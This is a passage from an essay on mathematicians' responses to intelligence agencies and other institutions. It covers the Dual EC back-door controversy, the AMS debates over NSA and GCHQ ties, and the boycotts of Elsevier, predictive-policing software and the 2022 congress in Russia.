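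NIST also asked seven outside experts, including Ronald Rivest of RSA, to find out what had gone wrong. Their reports appear in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), which NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology published that July. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door. He believed that NIST had acted in good faith but had deferred to the NSA over both the bias and the points, when it had no elliptic curve expert on its staff. NIST could easily have chosen new points in public, by a procedure that anyone could check. A NIST staff member told the experts that the agency had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one.

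Another of the seven, Steven Lipner of Microsoft, saw no clear signs that either agency had deliberately undermined the algorithm, but he criticised the secrecy about the points and NIST's poor records. The evidence for intent is circumstantial, since nobody outside the NSA has produced d. Richard George, who had been technical director of the NSA's defensive side, gave an innocent explanation in a talk in May 2014. He said the agency wanted the method for its own devices and assured NIST that nobody else would use something so slow and ugly. This explains why the NSA wanted the method certified, but not the $10 million contract, because an agency that expected no other users had no reason to pay a company to make Dual EC the default for its customers. It also does not explain why Johnson could not talk about a safer way to choose Q. Felten's reading is much more likely.

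### The argument in the Notices

In February 2014 the Notices of the American Mathematical Society published an article by Thomas Hales of the University of Pittsburgh that explained the mathematics of the back door to the society's members. George replied that August. He recalled that critics in the 1970s had suspected the NSA of sabotaging the internal tables of the Data Encryption Standard, when the agency's changes had strengthened the cipher against an attack that academics had not yet discovered. He wrote that he had never heard of a proven weakness linked to the NSA, "just innuendo".

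The precedent is real, although the NSA had also pushed for the cipher's short key. But academics could check the tables against the attack once they had discovered it, and they had no such way to check P and Q.

In February 2015 Michael Wertheimer, who had just retired as the NSA's director of research, called the agency's failure to drop Dual EC after researchers discovered the potential for a trapdoor "regrettable". He said the cost to the Defense Department of changing algorithms had not been a good enough reason to keep supporting it. He also defended the agency's conduct, writing that Dual EC was one of four generators and neither compulsory nor the default, that only certain Defense Department applications had to use the NSA's points, and that the public, NIST and the X9 committee had openly studied the trapdoor concerns in 2007.

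Each of these claims is narrowly true but omits something important. The standard had no default, but RSA's toolkit did. Vendors did not have to use the NSA's points, but they had to build them in to get a certificate. The 2007 study came at least two years after members of the drafting group learned of the problem.

The article's largest gap was that Wertheimer never said how the NSA had chosen P and Q. In *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*, Peter Woit of Columbia University saw two possible explanations. Either the agency had chosen the points innocently and for some reason would not say so, or it had built a back door and was using the society's journal to mislead mathematicians. An anonymous commenter objected that Wertheimer's sentence was clear, if cynical, and said only that he regretted supporting the algorithm after the public knew of the danger. But the article was unclear enough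 that Le Monde read it as a confession, while Woit thought at first glance that Wertheimer was claiming the NSA had not known.

The cryptographers Matthew Green, Ethan Heilman and Bruce Schneier replied in the June/July issue under the title "Misleading mathematicians". They argued that Wertheimer had avoided a direct denial because the evidence for a back door was overwhelming, and they listed what he had left out, including the payment to RSA and the ban on discussing how to generate the points. They said the standard made mathematical sense only as a vehicle for a back door. Wertheimer had asked for a fair reading of the NSA's record, so they cited its part in shortening the Data Encryption Standard's key and its attempts to control cryptographic research around 1980. They called on the NSA to address the back door question or explain why it would not. Thirty people signed the letter online,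 among them Hales, Leinster and Woit.

The agency did not answer. That June, Leinster (2015) complained in *More on the AMS and NSA* that the society's leaders had not responded in public either, although he praised the Notices for printing the debate. He and Woit also wanted the society to reconsider its ties with the agency.

### What NIST and its critics did next

NIST changed some of its rules. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015) said that NIST would name NSA staff as co-authors of standards they had co-written. The 2006 standard had only thanked them in its acknowledgements. NIST would also reply publicly to every public comment, and would adopt NSA algorithms only after outsiders had analysed them. On whether this would prevent another Dual EC, he wrote that the measures might help but "mostly they're not enough". He thought it more important to hire cryptographers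 who could tell when the NSA was wrong.

The best evidence that attitudes had changed came from ISO, where the NSA had got its way in 2003. In *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*, Menn (2017) reported that the agency wanted ISO to adopt two new encryption techniques, and that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel suspected it of promoting them because it knew how to break them. The NSA dropped all but the most powerful versions. The ISO experts sat on the body that made the decision and could withhold approval until the agency made concessions, whereas Gjøsteen, Shumow and Ferguson could only publish and hope that NIST would listen.

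## Calls to cut ties with the NSA since 2013

The NSA needed the votes of the experts on the ISO committee. Most mathematicians have no such vote, but the agency recruits their students and values its good standing with their societies. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, some mathematicians proposed denying the NSA both.

Besides the back door, they objected to mass surveillance. From June 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk and taking data from internet companies such as Google and Facebook. Leinster (2015), in *The AMS Must Justify Its Support of the NSA*, quoted the agency's description of its posture in 2011 as "collect it all". That year the British agency GCHQ reported intercepting more than 50 billion communication events a day.

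### What the critics proposed

Alexander Beilinson of the University of Chicago, who grew up in the Soviet Union, asked the AMS in the December 2013 Notices to sever all ties with the NSA. He wanted mathematicians to make working there "socially unacceptable", as working for the KGB had been for many people in his youth. Critics thought he was saying the two agencies were alike, but Leinster replied in the comments on the blog post *Severing Ties with the NSA* that Beilinson had only compared ways of shunning them. The precedent is discouraging, though, because the KGB lasted as long as the Soviet state did.

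Thomas Hales, who had explained the back door to the Notices' readers, paid for the Electronic Frontier Foundation to send someone to the Joint Mathematics Meetings in Baltimore in January 2014, where the NSA was recruiting. The meetings are the profession's main annual conference in the United States. In *Mathematicians Urge Colleagues To Refuse To Work For The NSA* (2014), Kashmir Hill reported for Forbes that the foundation's Yan Zhu had a tiny table, while the NSA had a large booth and gave away laundry bags with its logo. Whenever Zhu looked at the agency's sign-up sheet for internship interviews, it was full. Hales said he would now discourage his students from working for the agency.

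From 2002 to 2006, Keith Devlin of Stanford University worked on an unclassified project, funded by the Defense Department, that looked for ways to help analysts draw useful intelligence from huge amounts of data. He then worked on two more military projects, and when the last ended in 2011 he expected to continue. He explained his later refusal in *Mathematicians Discuss the Snowden Revelations*, a discussion in the June/July 2014 Notices introduced by Harris (2014) and the journal's deputy editor, Allyn Jackson. Devlin felt that the intelligence agencies had betrayed people like him, who had wanted to prevent another attack like that of 11 September 2001. He told Hill that mathematicians should refuse to work for the NSA until it followed the Constitution and showed that it could use mathematical tools responsibly.

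Devlin also argued from his research that mass surveillance does not catch terrorists. Their number is small and probably not growing, so an agency that collects data on more people mostly adds innocent ones. He gave no figures, but suppose 1,000 terrorists live among 300 million people, and a computer flags 99 per cent of the terrorists and only one innocent person in a thousand. It flags 990 terrorists and about 300,000 others, so roughly one flagged person in 300 is a terrorist. If the agency watches twice as many people but the number of terrorists stays the same, the proportion falls to about one in 600. An analyst must then persuade a chain of superiors to act on one of those names. Devlin wanted agents to find a few likely suspects through human informants, get a court order, and only then use the computers.

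The NSA could reply that it used bulk records differently, to trace the contacts of known suspects, which requires having the records already. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

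Leinster proposed the longest list of ways to withhold cooperation, which Boing Boing (2014) summarised from an article he wrote for New Scientist that April. Individuals could refuse to work for the NSA or GCHQ, and university heads could refuse to give professors leave to work there. National mathematical societies could reject the agencies' job advertisements and even expel members who worked for them. He thought mathematicians should at least discuss the issue.

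### The AMS's reply and the agency's defenders

Beilinson told Hill that he got letters of support, mostly from young mathematicians, but no answer from the AMS. When Hill asked, the society's president, David Vogan, and its executive director, Donald McClure, replied that it would neither discourage members from working for the NSA nor stop helping with the agency's grants. They noted that the grants excluded cryptology and classified research. They believed that most members supported the programme. The society had held a mail ballot over Star Wars money in 1988, but it did not hold one to test this belief.

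Their reply did not address Beilinson's objection, which was to the agency itself, regardless of the mathematics it funded. The government's description of the grants includes increasing mathematical talent for the NSA's benefit, so the programme can help the agency recruit even if the research is harmless.

Vogan's view was harsher than the joint statement. He told Bohannon that if the NSA had deliberately broken commercial encryption, this was like falsifying medical research for profit. In 2014 he raised the matter with one of the society's governing committees and found the meeting "terrible", because his colleagues had little interest even in a public statement about the agency's ethics. The American Mathematical Society's *Council Minutes* (2014) for that April contain no decision about the NSA. The Council discusses one chosen topic at each April meeting, and that year it spent 48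 minutes on MathSciNet, the society's database of publications.

The Notices struggled to find anyone to write in the NSA's defence. Harris and Jackson suspected that the law prevented some of those who declined from speaking freely. Richard George and Michael Wertheimer eventually wrote, but both had worked for the agency. Andrew Odlyzko of the University of Minnesota made a more independent case for keeping ties. He had worked on cryptography for three decades without holding a security clearance.

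Odlyzko thought that the country's preoccupation with terrorism was absurd, that the NSA's mass surveillance programmes were largely unnecessary, and that its weakening of security standards was inexcusable. But he also thought that nearly all responsible officials had supported what the agency did, that private companies were about to collect far more data and guard it less well, and that the country needed an agency to spy on hostile powers and protect its own networks. He therefore wanted reform and closer oversight, and he did not discourage his students from applying to the NSA.

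On Leinster's blog, the mathematician Mike Shulman went further, writing that mathematicians at the NSA and GCHQ protect free societies as much as soldiers do and deserve more honour from their colleagues. He accepted that the NSA often overstepped its bounds, but thought Congress and the public should restrain it without treating its staff as outcasts.

Devlin and Odlyzko agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about the remedy. Later events partly favour Odlyzko. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection of telephone records, and in June Congress passed a law ending it. But the court and Congress acted only after Snowden had broken the law to reveal the programme. Devlin had not specified who would decide whether the NSA had met his conditions, so neither the agency nor his colleagues could tell whether the new law was enough to end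 his refusal.

### Complicity and influence from inside

Leinster told the AMS that cooperating with the NSA was as political as withdrawing would be. He was right that the society could not avoid taking a position, but this does not show which one it should have taken. A commenter on his blog argued that the president, Congress and the courts were ultimately responsible for the spying. Leinster replied that the people who carry it out are responsible too, including mathematicians and the divers who attach listening devices to undersea cables.

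How much responsibility a mathematician bears depends on the work. Charles Seife, a mathematician who became a journalism professor, wrote in Slate that he was sorry to have helped the NSA. He had worked there briefly two decades earlier, when the agency insisted that it would never turn its tools on Americans. An algebraist with an NSA grant is much less directly involved in the surveillance, and Leinster himself thought that most of it depended on engineering and computing. Korman and Tong argued that mathematicians still have a duty to see that the power of mathematics is used responsibly. But that duty would fall equally on mathematicians who never took the agency's money, so it is a better reason to speak out than to refuse a grant.

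Stefan Forcey, who criticised the NSA in the January 2014 Notices, still thought its grants deserved encouragement. He compared the security state to a working elephant and asked whether mathematicians who cut their ties would be cutting the reins. Another commenter thought the mathematicians inside the agencies were the best people to change them.

A commenter named abhisaha answered with two tests for joining an organisation in order to improve it: whether most of what it does should exist at all, and whether an ethical person can change it from inside or at least do only the good parts of its work. The commenter thought that the NSA failed both, and cited William Binney, a mathematician, and Thomas Drake, a senior official, who had both taken complaints through official channels. The FBI raided Binney's home in 2007. Prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act in 2010, but reduced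 the case to a misdemeanour the next year.

The case for working from inside the agency is hard to judge, because the public would probably never hear of an employee who talked a manager out of a bad idea. But academics on a grant or a summer visit have no authority over the agency's programmes, and after the visit they may not even describe what worried them. If anyone holds the reins Forcey wrote of, it is Congress and the courts.

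### Academic freedom and the cost of refusing

Leinster's proposals differ in whom they would burden. A society could refuse the NSA's advertisements and still leave its members free to work there. Expelling those who do, or refusing them university leave, would punish colleagues for lawful work, and a society or university head could later use the same power against someone who refuses military research. The physicist Christopher Monroe of the University of Maryland, who had held an NSA grant, told Scientific American that he was free to publish in the open literature and had no problem with the agency's research facilities on his campus.

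Universities can refuse classified work without judging the NSA's conduct. Academics who do such work cannot publish it freely, teach it or share it with foreign colleagues, and many American universities already keep it off campus for that reason. A ban on classified work would have covered the agency's codebreaking but not its open grants.

A commenter who signed as "Just Want a Paycheck" thought Beilinson had misjudged the problem. Many mathematicians go to the NSA because they cannot find a university post, the commenter wrote, and Beilinson would do more good by lobbying Congress for a much larger National Science Foundation budget. Shulman objected that some people prefer the agency to academic life. Zhu's experience in Baltimore supports the commenter's point, since she found that students mainly wanted a job after graduating. She advised the pure mathematicians among them to learn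 to program.

The four best-known critics all worked at universities. Devlin gave up a line of funded research, but the others had no income from the agency to lose, while the graduates they hoped to dissuade might lose a first job. This is a good reason for professors not to condemn a graduate who joins the NSA, but it does not justify professors continuing to take its grants or the AMS continuing to give it a stall, because most of the loss from ending either would fall on people with secure posts.

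### The cryptographers and Rogaway

Academics in computer security were more uneasy than pure mathematicians, partly because the NSA had tampered with standards they relied on. In October 2013, 47 technologists protested that President Obama's panel reviewing the agency included no independent technologist. In January 2014, more than fifty American researchers in cryptography and security published an open letter condemning mass surveillance and the deliberate weakening of standards. That May, members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research adopted a resolution in Copenhagen repudiating both practices.

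The cryptographers' society made the kind of public statement that Vogan could not get from the AMS. Neither the letter nor the resolution called for anyone to refuse the NSA's money or jobs.

Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, had already sworn not to take the NSA's money. He complained to Scientific American that most researchers "have never met a funding source they do not like". In a December 2015 lecture in Auckland, "The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work", he argued that cryptography is inherently political because it "rearranges power". He meant that a system's design determines who can read, hide or control what.

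One of Rogaway's examples was identity-based encryption, in which a person's e-mail address serves as the public key, so a sender never has to look one up. Users cannot create their own private keys, however. A central authority must compute them all, and it can therefore read everyone's messages. Researchers usually presented this as a technical detail, but Rogaway saw it as a decision to trust whoever ran the authority. He thought his field had neglected privacy in favor of problems that were elegant or useful to business and government. He urged colleagues to think twice about military funding and to build tools that make mass surveillance expensive.

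Someone can accept that cryptography is political and still work for the NSA if they think the agency is on the right side, so Rogaway also had to argue that mass surveillance makes people conform and threatens democracy. His reasoning applies better to people who design systems than to most AMS members, because a theorem about elliptic curves does not determine who holds the keys.

His advice to build things has had more visible results than anyone's refusal. Between 2014 and 2020 the share of web pages loaded over encrypted connections rose from roughly a third to about four fifths. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that the Electronic Frontier Foundation helped found, gave websites free encryption certificates, and Google ranked encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. An eavesdropper on a cable can still see which sites people visit, but much less of what they read and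 write there.

### The Just Mathematics Collective and the Bowdoin professor

The campaign to cut ties with the NSA revived in 2021, less than a year after other mathematicians had called for a boycott of work with the police. In *The Just Mathematics Collective*, Leinster (2021) introduced an international group that wanted to move mathematics "towards justice" and had written a ten-page statement on the profession's ties with the NSA. He signed the statement, although he did not agree with every line.

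People who signed the group's pledge promised not to collaborate with the agency in any way or apply for its grants. Tarik Aougab, one of the founders, also asked professors not to write letters of recommendation for jobs there, to cut off the supply of recruits. His request goes further than Devlin's refusal or Hales's discouragement. A refused letter harms the student, who may not share the professor's objection.

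On 5 January 2023 about ten members each of the collective and the Muslim Justice League, a Boston civil rights group, entered the careers fair at the Joint Mathematics Meetings in Boston. They stood beside the NSA's table with a banner reading "MATH MINUS MILITARISM" and handed out pamphlets on the surveillance of Muslims and others. Middle East Eye's *Math minus militarism* (2023) reported that 70 people signed the pledge at the conference, and that the organisers eventually made the protesters leave. The collective blamed opposition from the AMS. Scott Turner, the society's spokesman, said that the protesters had stepped between visitors and the tables.

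The 70 people who signed the pledge were probably not going to apply to the NSA anyway. Middle East Eye did not report how many were students or American citizens, and the agency can hire only citizens. If the signers had been likely recruits, their signatures would matter, because 70 is about twice the number of mathematicians the NSA is estimated to hire each year.

In February 2025 Jack O'Brien, an associate professor of mathematics at Bowdoin College in Maine, announced in the student newspaper, The Bowdoin Orient, that he would no longer keep quiet about his department's links with the NSA. In *Complicity's rupture* (2025) he wrote that two senior colleagues had worked with or for the agency. He had inferred this from references to security clearances, visits to its research centres and gaps in their published records. He presented no document, and such work would have been lawful. O'Brien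 had no NSA job or grant to give up. He promised to spend the rest of his time at the college encouraging critical thinking in the department, but made no specific demand of the college. One reader praised his bravery, while another asked why the newspaper had printed an attack on named colleagues.

O'Brien also estimated that the NSA employs about 600 mathematicians and that five to ten times as many work for it from universities, perhaps as many as 15 per cent of those eligible. He gave no source for the five-to-ten figure, and the known routes for academics, such as sabbaticals and summer programmes, seem too small to account for thousands of people. He put the agency's budget for mathematical research at about $400 million, but Scientific American had reported a similar sum, from a leaked document, as the NSA's spending on all research and technology, only a fraction of which might be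 spent outside the agency.

### Grants, advertisements and stalls

The largest change since 2013 is that the NSA stopped giving new research grants to individual mathematicians. *NSA Axes Math Grants* (Leinster, 2016) quotes the agency's announcement that it would fund no new proposals in the budget year starting in October 2016. The agency has not resumed these grants, and still gives its budget as the reason.

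| Tie | Around the time of the disclosures | Latest position found |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants to individuals | More than $3.3 million in 2013; 45 grants in 2014 | No new grants since the 2017 budget year |
| Conference grants | 9 in 2014 | Still on offer, up to $25,000 each |
| Undergraduate research programmes | Funded | Funded, with courses planned for summer 2027 |
| Sabbaticals at the NSA | On offer | On offer |
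| Stall at the Joint Mathematics Meetings | Large booth in 2014 | Booth and logo for a $7,500 sponsorship in 2023 |
| AMS policy | Cooperation, with AMS panels ranking grant proposals | Cooperation, with a committee that reviews the relationship, as of 2023 |

John Baez, a mathematician who writes for the same blog as Leinster, wondered whether the agency had cut the grants because it was sick of the bad publicity. Leinster replied that the agency would never admit this. The budget is the likelier explanation. In 2014, Harris and Jackson mentioned recent cuts to the programme. The NSA was also stretching its money that year by refusing grants to anyone whose research another federal agency already supported. Sixteen mathematicians declined NSA awards in 2014 because they had other federal support, so a count of declined grants would greatly exaggerate conscientious refusal. If the agency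 had wanted to escape criticism, it would also have had reason to stop sponsoring conferences, where its name is most visible.

The NSA seems to have kept the spending that brings it into contact with students and potential staff. The University of Alabama in Huntsville, for example, advertises eight-week NSA-funded undergraduate research programmes for the summers of 2026 and 2027. The end of the individual grants gave Beilinson part of what he wanted, but it happened without any decision by the AMS, and academics in fields such as number theory lost funding.

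The NSA continued to advertise and to recruit at conferences. A reader of Leinster's blog pointed out that the Notices carried an NSA advertisement in April 2015, two months after it printed his letter. Turner told Middle East Eye in 2023 that the society recognised that some mathematicians found the relationship "problematic", and that its Committee on the Profession routinely examined it. He said that members could express their opposition in the Notices, as they had for nine years.

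The NSA did worry about hiring. Its director, Admiral Michael Rogers, said at Stanford in November 2014 that the biggest challenge was "getting people in the door in this environment". Technology companies also wanted the students he was addressing, so his remark does not show how much of the difficulty came from Snowden's disclosures and how much from Silicon Valley salaries. He did not single out mathematicians, and the full sign-up sheet in Baltimore ten months earlier suggests that they were still applying.

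### The British debate over GCHQ

In November 2013 Leinster, a member of the London Mathematical Society, asked its officers about its relationship with GCHQ. He worried that the British agency had fewer legal restraints than the NSA, since GCHQ's own lawyers had described its oversight regime as light. By December he had heard informally that the society's Council had agreed unanimously to state its connections with GCHQ publicly. One was that GCHQ helped pay for the society's courses for graduate students. The society's newsletter printed Leinster's article "Should mathematicians cooperate with GCHQ?" in April 2014, and his New Scientist piece that month drew coverage in France and Germany.

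Leinster had seen a similar argument in his previous department, in Glasgow, when a consultancy that did much of its work for the arms industry offered to sponsor doctoral students. One colleague would have considered resigning, another was proud of having worked with the military, and some thought it was none of their business. The plan fell through, apparently for reasons unrelated to the objections.

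GCHQ did not pull back from mathematics after its connections were disclosed. At the end of 2016 Leinster wrote that the agency was aggressively expanding its mathematics grants while the NSA cut its own, and that it consistently refused to discuss the social effects of its work with mathematicians. Parliament had just passed the Investigatory Powers Act, which gave the agencies' bulk collection an explicit legal basis and gave judges a role in approving warrants. British critics could no longer hope that legislators would end the practice, as Congress had ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. The Heilbronn Institute has since paid for doctoral students across the country, so British departments that refused GCHQ's money now would probably give up more than in 2013.

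## Three public boycotts: Elsevier, the police and the International Congress

Few mathematicians have an NSA grant or a GCHQ fellowship, so most people who sign a pledge against the agencies give up nothing. But nearly all research mathematicians publish papers, and many travel to conferences. Since 2012 they have organised large boycotts of Elsevier, police departments and the International Congress of Mathematicians. Three psychologists later checked whether the people who signed the Elsevier pledge had kept their promises.

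### Elsevier and The Cost of Knowledge

In January 2012 Timothy Gowers of Cambridge University wrote on his blog that he would no longer publish in journals owned by Elsevier, the largest scientific publisher, or referee papers for them. Gowers had won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. He suggested a website where others could make the same pledge, and within days a reader, Tyler Neylon, built one called The Cost of Knowledge. Signers could promise to stop publishing with Elsevier, refereeing for it, doing editorial work for it, or all three.

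Elsevier depended on this work, which academics mostly did unpaid, and sold the journals back to their universities. The signers objected to its prices and to its large bundles of journals, which included titles that libraries did not want. They also objected to its support for the Research Works Act, a bill that would have stopped American agencies from requiring free access to the papers they had paid for.

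A blogger at The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), a blog about academic publishing, rebutted the complaint about bundles. The blogger wrote that Elsevier sold every journal separately and that libraries were drawn to bundles by the low price per title. This was correct, and the boycotters should not have written that Elsevier forced libraries to buy bundles. But separate subscriptions were so expensive that a library needing a few dozen titles often saved little by refusing the rest.

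At the end of February Elsevier withdrew its support for the bill, which had angered scientists far beyond mathematics, and the sponsors dropped it the same day. The company also gave up some income from a small field by promising to charge no more than $11 an article for its core mathematics journals and making their older papers free to read. It went on selling journals in bundles, and its operating margin hardly changed, at about 38 per cent in 2012 and 37 per cent in 2018.

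Reed Elsevier, the publisher's parent company, had given up its arms fair business under similar pressure in 2007. Doctors, academics and the editors of its own medical journal, The Lancet, had protested against the fairs, which included a large one in London. The chief executive said that important customers and authors had real concerns. Arms fairs brought in only about half a per cent of the company's turnover, whereas subscriptions were most of what Elsevier sold.

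### Whether the signers kept their word

Nearly 16,000 people signed in the first four years, and more than 80 per cent of them promised not to publish with Elsevier. In *On the Cost of Knowledge*, Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016) checked whether signers in chemistry and psychology, about 500 in each field, had kept that promise. They searched Google Scholar, ResearchGate, personal websites and other sources for each signer's publications, then compared the date the journal received each paper with the date the person had signed, which Neylon supplied.

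| Signers who promised not to publish with Elsevier | Share |
|---|---|
| Not identifiable | 21% |
| No publications found since signing | 19% |
| At least one paper with Elsevier since signing | 23% |
| Papers only with other publishers | 37% |

Among the signers who had published anything, 38 per cent had broken the promise by publishing with Elsevier. Among all signers, including those who had published nothing, 29 per cent of the chemists had published with Elsevier, compared with 17 per cent of the psychologists.

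Heyman and his colleagues thought 38 per cent was too harsh a measure of broken promises. A scientist with many co-authors does not always choose the journal, as a few signers had pointed out when they signed. The sole, first or last author usually leads the work, and signers held none of these positions on 46 per cent of the psychology papers and 65 per cent of the chemistry papers. If the same shares hold for people, only about one publishing signer in six broke the promise while in a good position to prevent it. Some signers may not have known that Elsevier owned the Cell Press journals, and others had used Elsevier's open-access options, which let anyone read the paper free.

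Other weaknesses of the method bias the results in the signers' favor. The study covered only accepted papers, so it missed any that Elsevier's journals had rejected or were still reviewing. When a paper did not show whether its author had submitted it before or after signing, the researchers gave the author the benefit of the doubt.

A larger problem is that the study had no comparison group. Suppose Elsevier publishes a fifth of the papers in some field. A researcher who publishes five papers without regard to who owns the journals has about a one in three chance of avoiding Elsevier (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so about two thirds of such researchers would publish with Elsevier at least once. If the real figure for people who never signed were close to that, 38 per cent would mean that the pledge had changed a good deal of behaviour. The study also left out mathematicians, who had started the boycott.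 They have fewer co-authors than chemists and can choose good journals owned by learned societies, so they probably found the pledge easier to keep.

Even so, too few researchers took part to hurt Elsevier. Heyman and colleagues extended their results to all fields and estimated that about 5,000 researchers were clearly keeping the promise. They also noted that few people had signed recently. They called the signers' position a social dilemma, since each could gain by publishing in a strong Elsevier journal while relying on the others' sacrifice to change the company.

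Groups that could act together did better. In 2006 the whole editorial board of Elsevier's mathematics journal Topology resigned and founded a rival journal with the London Mathematical Society. Topology soon closed. In 2015 the editors of the linguistics journal Lingua resigned together and started an open-access journal, Glossa.

That same year the Dutch universities, which negotiated with Elsevier jointly, began a boycott in stages. They asked academics who edited Elsevier journals to resign, and LSE (2015) reported on its blog that they might then ask scientists to stop publishing in those journals. The Dutch government, which aimed to make all Dutch research papers free to read by 2024, supported them. Within months Elsevier agreed to make Dutch scientists' papers free to read gradually, although critics thought the deal offered little.

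The University of California, which paid Elsevier about $11 million a year, let its contract lapse in 2019, and some of its scientists started their own boycott. In *Boycotting Elsevier Is Not Enough*, Khoo predicted that the company would survive, as it had survived the mathematicians' boycott. It did, but in 2021 it signed a contract that made the university's papers open access by default. Elsevier noticed the loss of the university's subscription at once, but did not notice when a single chemist sent a paper elsewhere.

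### The letter against police work

In June 2020, three weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, ten mathematicians wrote a letter asking their colleagues to stop working with police departments. The ten included Tarik Aougab, who later co-founded the Just Mathematics Collective, and Cathy O'Neil, whom the NSA had once tried to recruit. More than 1,400 researchers signed the letter that summer, and the Notices printed it in October. The ten objected mainly to predictive policing, software that uses past crime records to forecast where crimes will occur. They also wanted public audits of any algorithm with a large effect on people's lives.

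The best-known product, PredPol, grew out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles, by the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham and the mathematician George Mohler. They borrowed a model from the study of earthquakes, in which each shock makes aftershocks nearby more likely. The software divided a city into squares about 150 metres across and gave each one a score:

score at time t = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

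Here μ is the square's background rate of crime and the tᵢ are the times of past crimes there. Each past crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω determines how fast its effect fades. At the start of a shift, officers received a map of the squares with the highest scores.

The model uses recorded crimes, which leave out those that nobody sees or reports. Suppose two squares have the same amount of drug dealing, but the police have recorded eleven cases in one and ten in the other. The software sends a patrol to the first square. The officers find dealing there because that is where they are looking, and they add a twelfth case. The wider gap makes the software more likely to send them back the next day. In 2016 the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published method on drug records from Oakland, California. They found that it would have targeted Black people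 at about twice the rate of white people, although surveys suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates.

The company answered that it did not forecast drug crimes. This was a reasonable defence, since victims report most burglaries and car thefts, and patrols affect those records much less than drug records. Brantingham and Mohler, who had co-founded the company, had also tested their method in trials with the police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, where it predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the police's own analysts did. When they later analysed arrests from the Los Angeles trials with a colleague, Matthew Valasik, they found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested between patrols that followed the software's forecasts and those that followed the analysts'.

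The Notices printed three letters opposing the boycott alongside the original. The Just Mathematics Collective's reply, *Towards a Mathematics Beyond Police and Prisons*, quotes two of them at length. Ingrid Daubechies, Ezra Miller and Cynthia Rudin of Duke University complained that the boycotters had stated no demands and no condition for ending the boycott. They thought that if software produced racist results, it was irresponsible to stop trying to fix it. Rudin had helped the police in Cambridge, Massachusetts, link burglaries committed by the same people. Daubechies had signed the founding statement of the Elsevier boycott, so she did not object to boycotts as such.

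Daniel Krashen argued that the police would keep patrolling whatever mathematicians did, and that mathematicians could do little about officers' own biases without experts to help design the algorithms. He wanted critics to engage with colleagues who had worked on these problems rather than cast doubt on them. Sol Garfunkel, who ran an organisation that promotes mathematical modelling in teaching, also opposed the boycott.

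The collective answered that its objection did not depend on bias. It wanted to abolish the police and thought that even a perfectly fair forecast would strengthen an oppressive institution, so no condition could end the boycott. It accepted that most signers were "presumably at no risk of collaborating with police". Their signatures were meant to make such work less respectable among mathematicians.

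Someone who does not want to abolish the police can reject this argument and still share the original worry about flawed records. Krashen overstated the need to take part, because Lum and Isaac influenced the debate from outside by testing a method on public data, but they could do this only because Mohler and his colleagues had published the method. A boycott that drove mathematicians out of the field might leave the work to companies that publish nothing.

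### What became of the software

Several police departments stopped using PredPol before the letter appeared. Mountain View and Palo Alto, in California, had dropped it after disappointing results. The Los Angeles police, its most prominent customer, stopped using it in April 2020, two months before the letter, and the chief blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had campaigned against it for years, and in 2019 the department's inspector general had reported that the data were not good enough to establish whether it reduced crime.

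Santa Cruz, another early user, became the first American city to ban predictive policing on 23 June 2020, eight days after the date on the mathematicians' letter. Its police chief had already suspended the software in 2017. New Orleans and Oakland passed bans within the next seven months. Mass protests against the police took place in American cities that summer, so the letter can have added only a little to the pressure on councils.

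PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. In October 2023 The Markup, a news organisation, compared 23,631 of the company's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with police records, and fewer than 100 matched a reported crime. The company closed at the end of that year. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers, took over some of Geolitica's customers and continued to sell its own software for directing patrols. Since 2025 the European Union has banned systems that predict from profiling alone whether a person will commit a crime, but the ban does not cover forecasts about places.

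Tight budgets and poor results therefore led the most prominent customers to drop the software, and laws barred it in a few cities. No police department is known to have lost its software because a mathematician refused to work on it.

### The congress that left Russia

The International Congress of Mathematicians matters to the whole profession, whereas police work concerned a small minority of mathematicians. The congress meets every four years, and the International Mathematical Union, a federation of national organisations, presents the Fields Medals there. In 2018 the union chose St Petersburg for the 2022 congress.

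More than 380 people signed a call to boycott the International Congress in St Petersburg, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians Protest Russia Hosting Major Conference* (2022). They cited human rights violations, the annexation of Crimea and the Russian government's role in organising and funding the event. The campaigners also collected statements of concern from 122 invited speakers, about half of those on the programme. Societies in Sweden, Poland, Lithuania, Norway and Finland spoke out, but the union continued planning for St Petersburg for more than three years.

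On 22 February 2022 the American Mathematical Society said it had no plans to send representatives to the congress, and it suspended its travel grants. Russia invaded Ukraine two days later. The union's executive committee happened to begin its annual meeting the same day, as Helge Holden, then its secretary general, recalled in the European Mathematical Society's magazine. By 26 February the committee had decided unanimously to hold the congress online, without Russian government money or officials, and to move the union's General Assembly and the prize ceremony to another country. Both took place in Helsinki. The lectures were free for anyone to watch, and more than 500,000 viewers had watched them by early 2023.

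The boycott's organisers, a group of Ukrainian mathematicians, got what they had asked for but regretted that the union had waited for the invasion. The war was clearly the cause, since Holden wrote that cooperation with the Russian organisers had gone well until then. But the campaign and the societies' statements had shown the committee how many speakers and delegations it would lose if it went ahead. The European Mathematical Society (2022) also called on the committee not to meet in Russia, the day before the committee announced its decision.

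### The congress that stayed in Philadelphia

The union had one bid to host the 2026 congress, from the United States, and chose Philadelphia. In January 2026 the French Mathematical Society, or SMF (2026), announced that it would not have a stand there. It doubted that participants would get visas, and it worried about safety in a country where people regularly talked of martial law. Brazil's society also gave up its stand.

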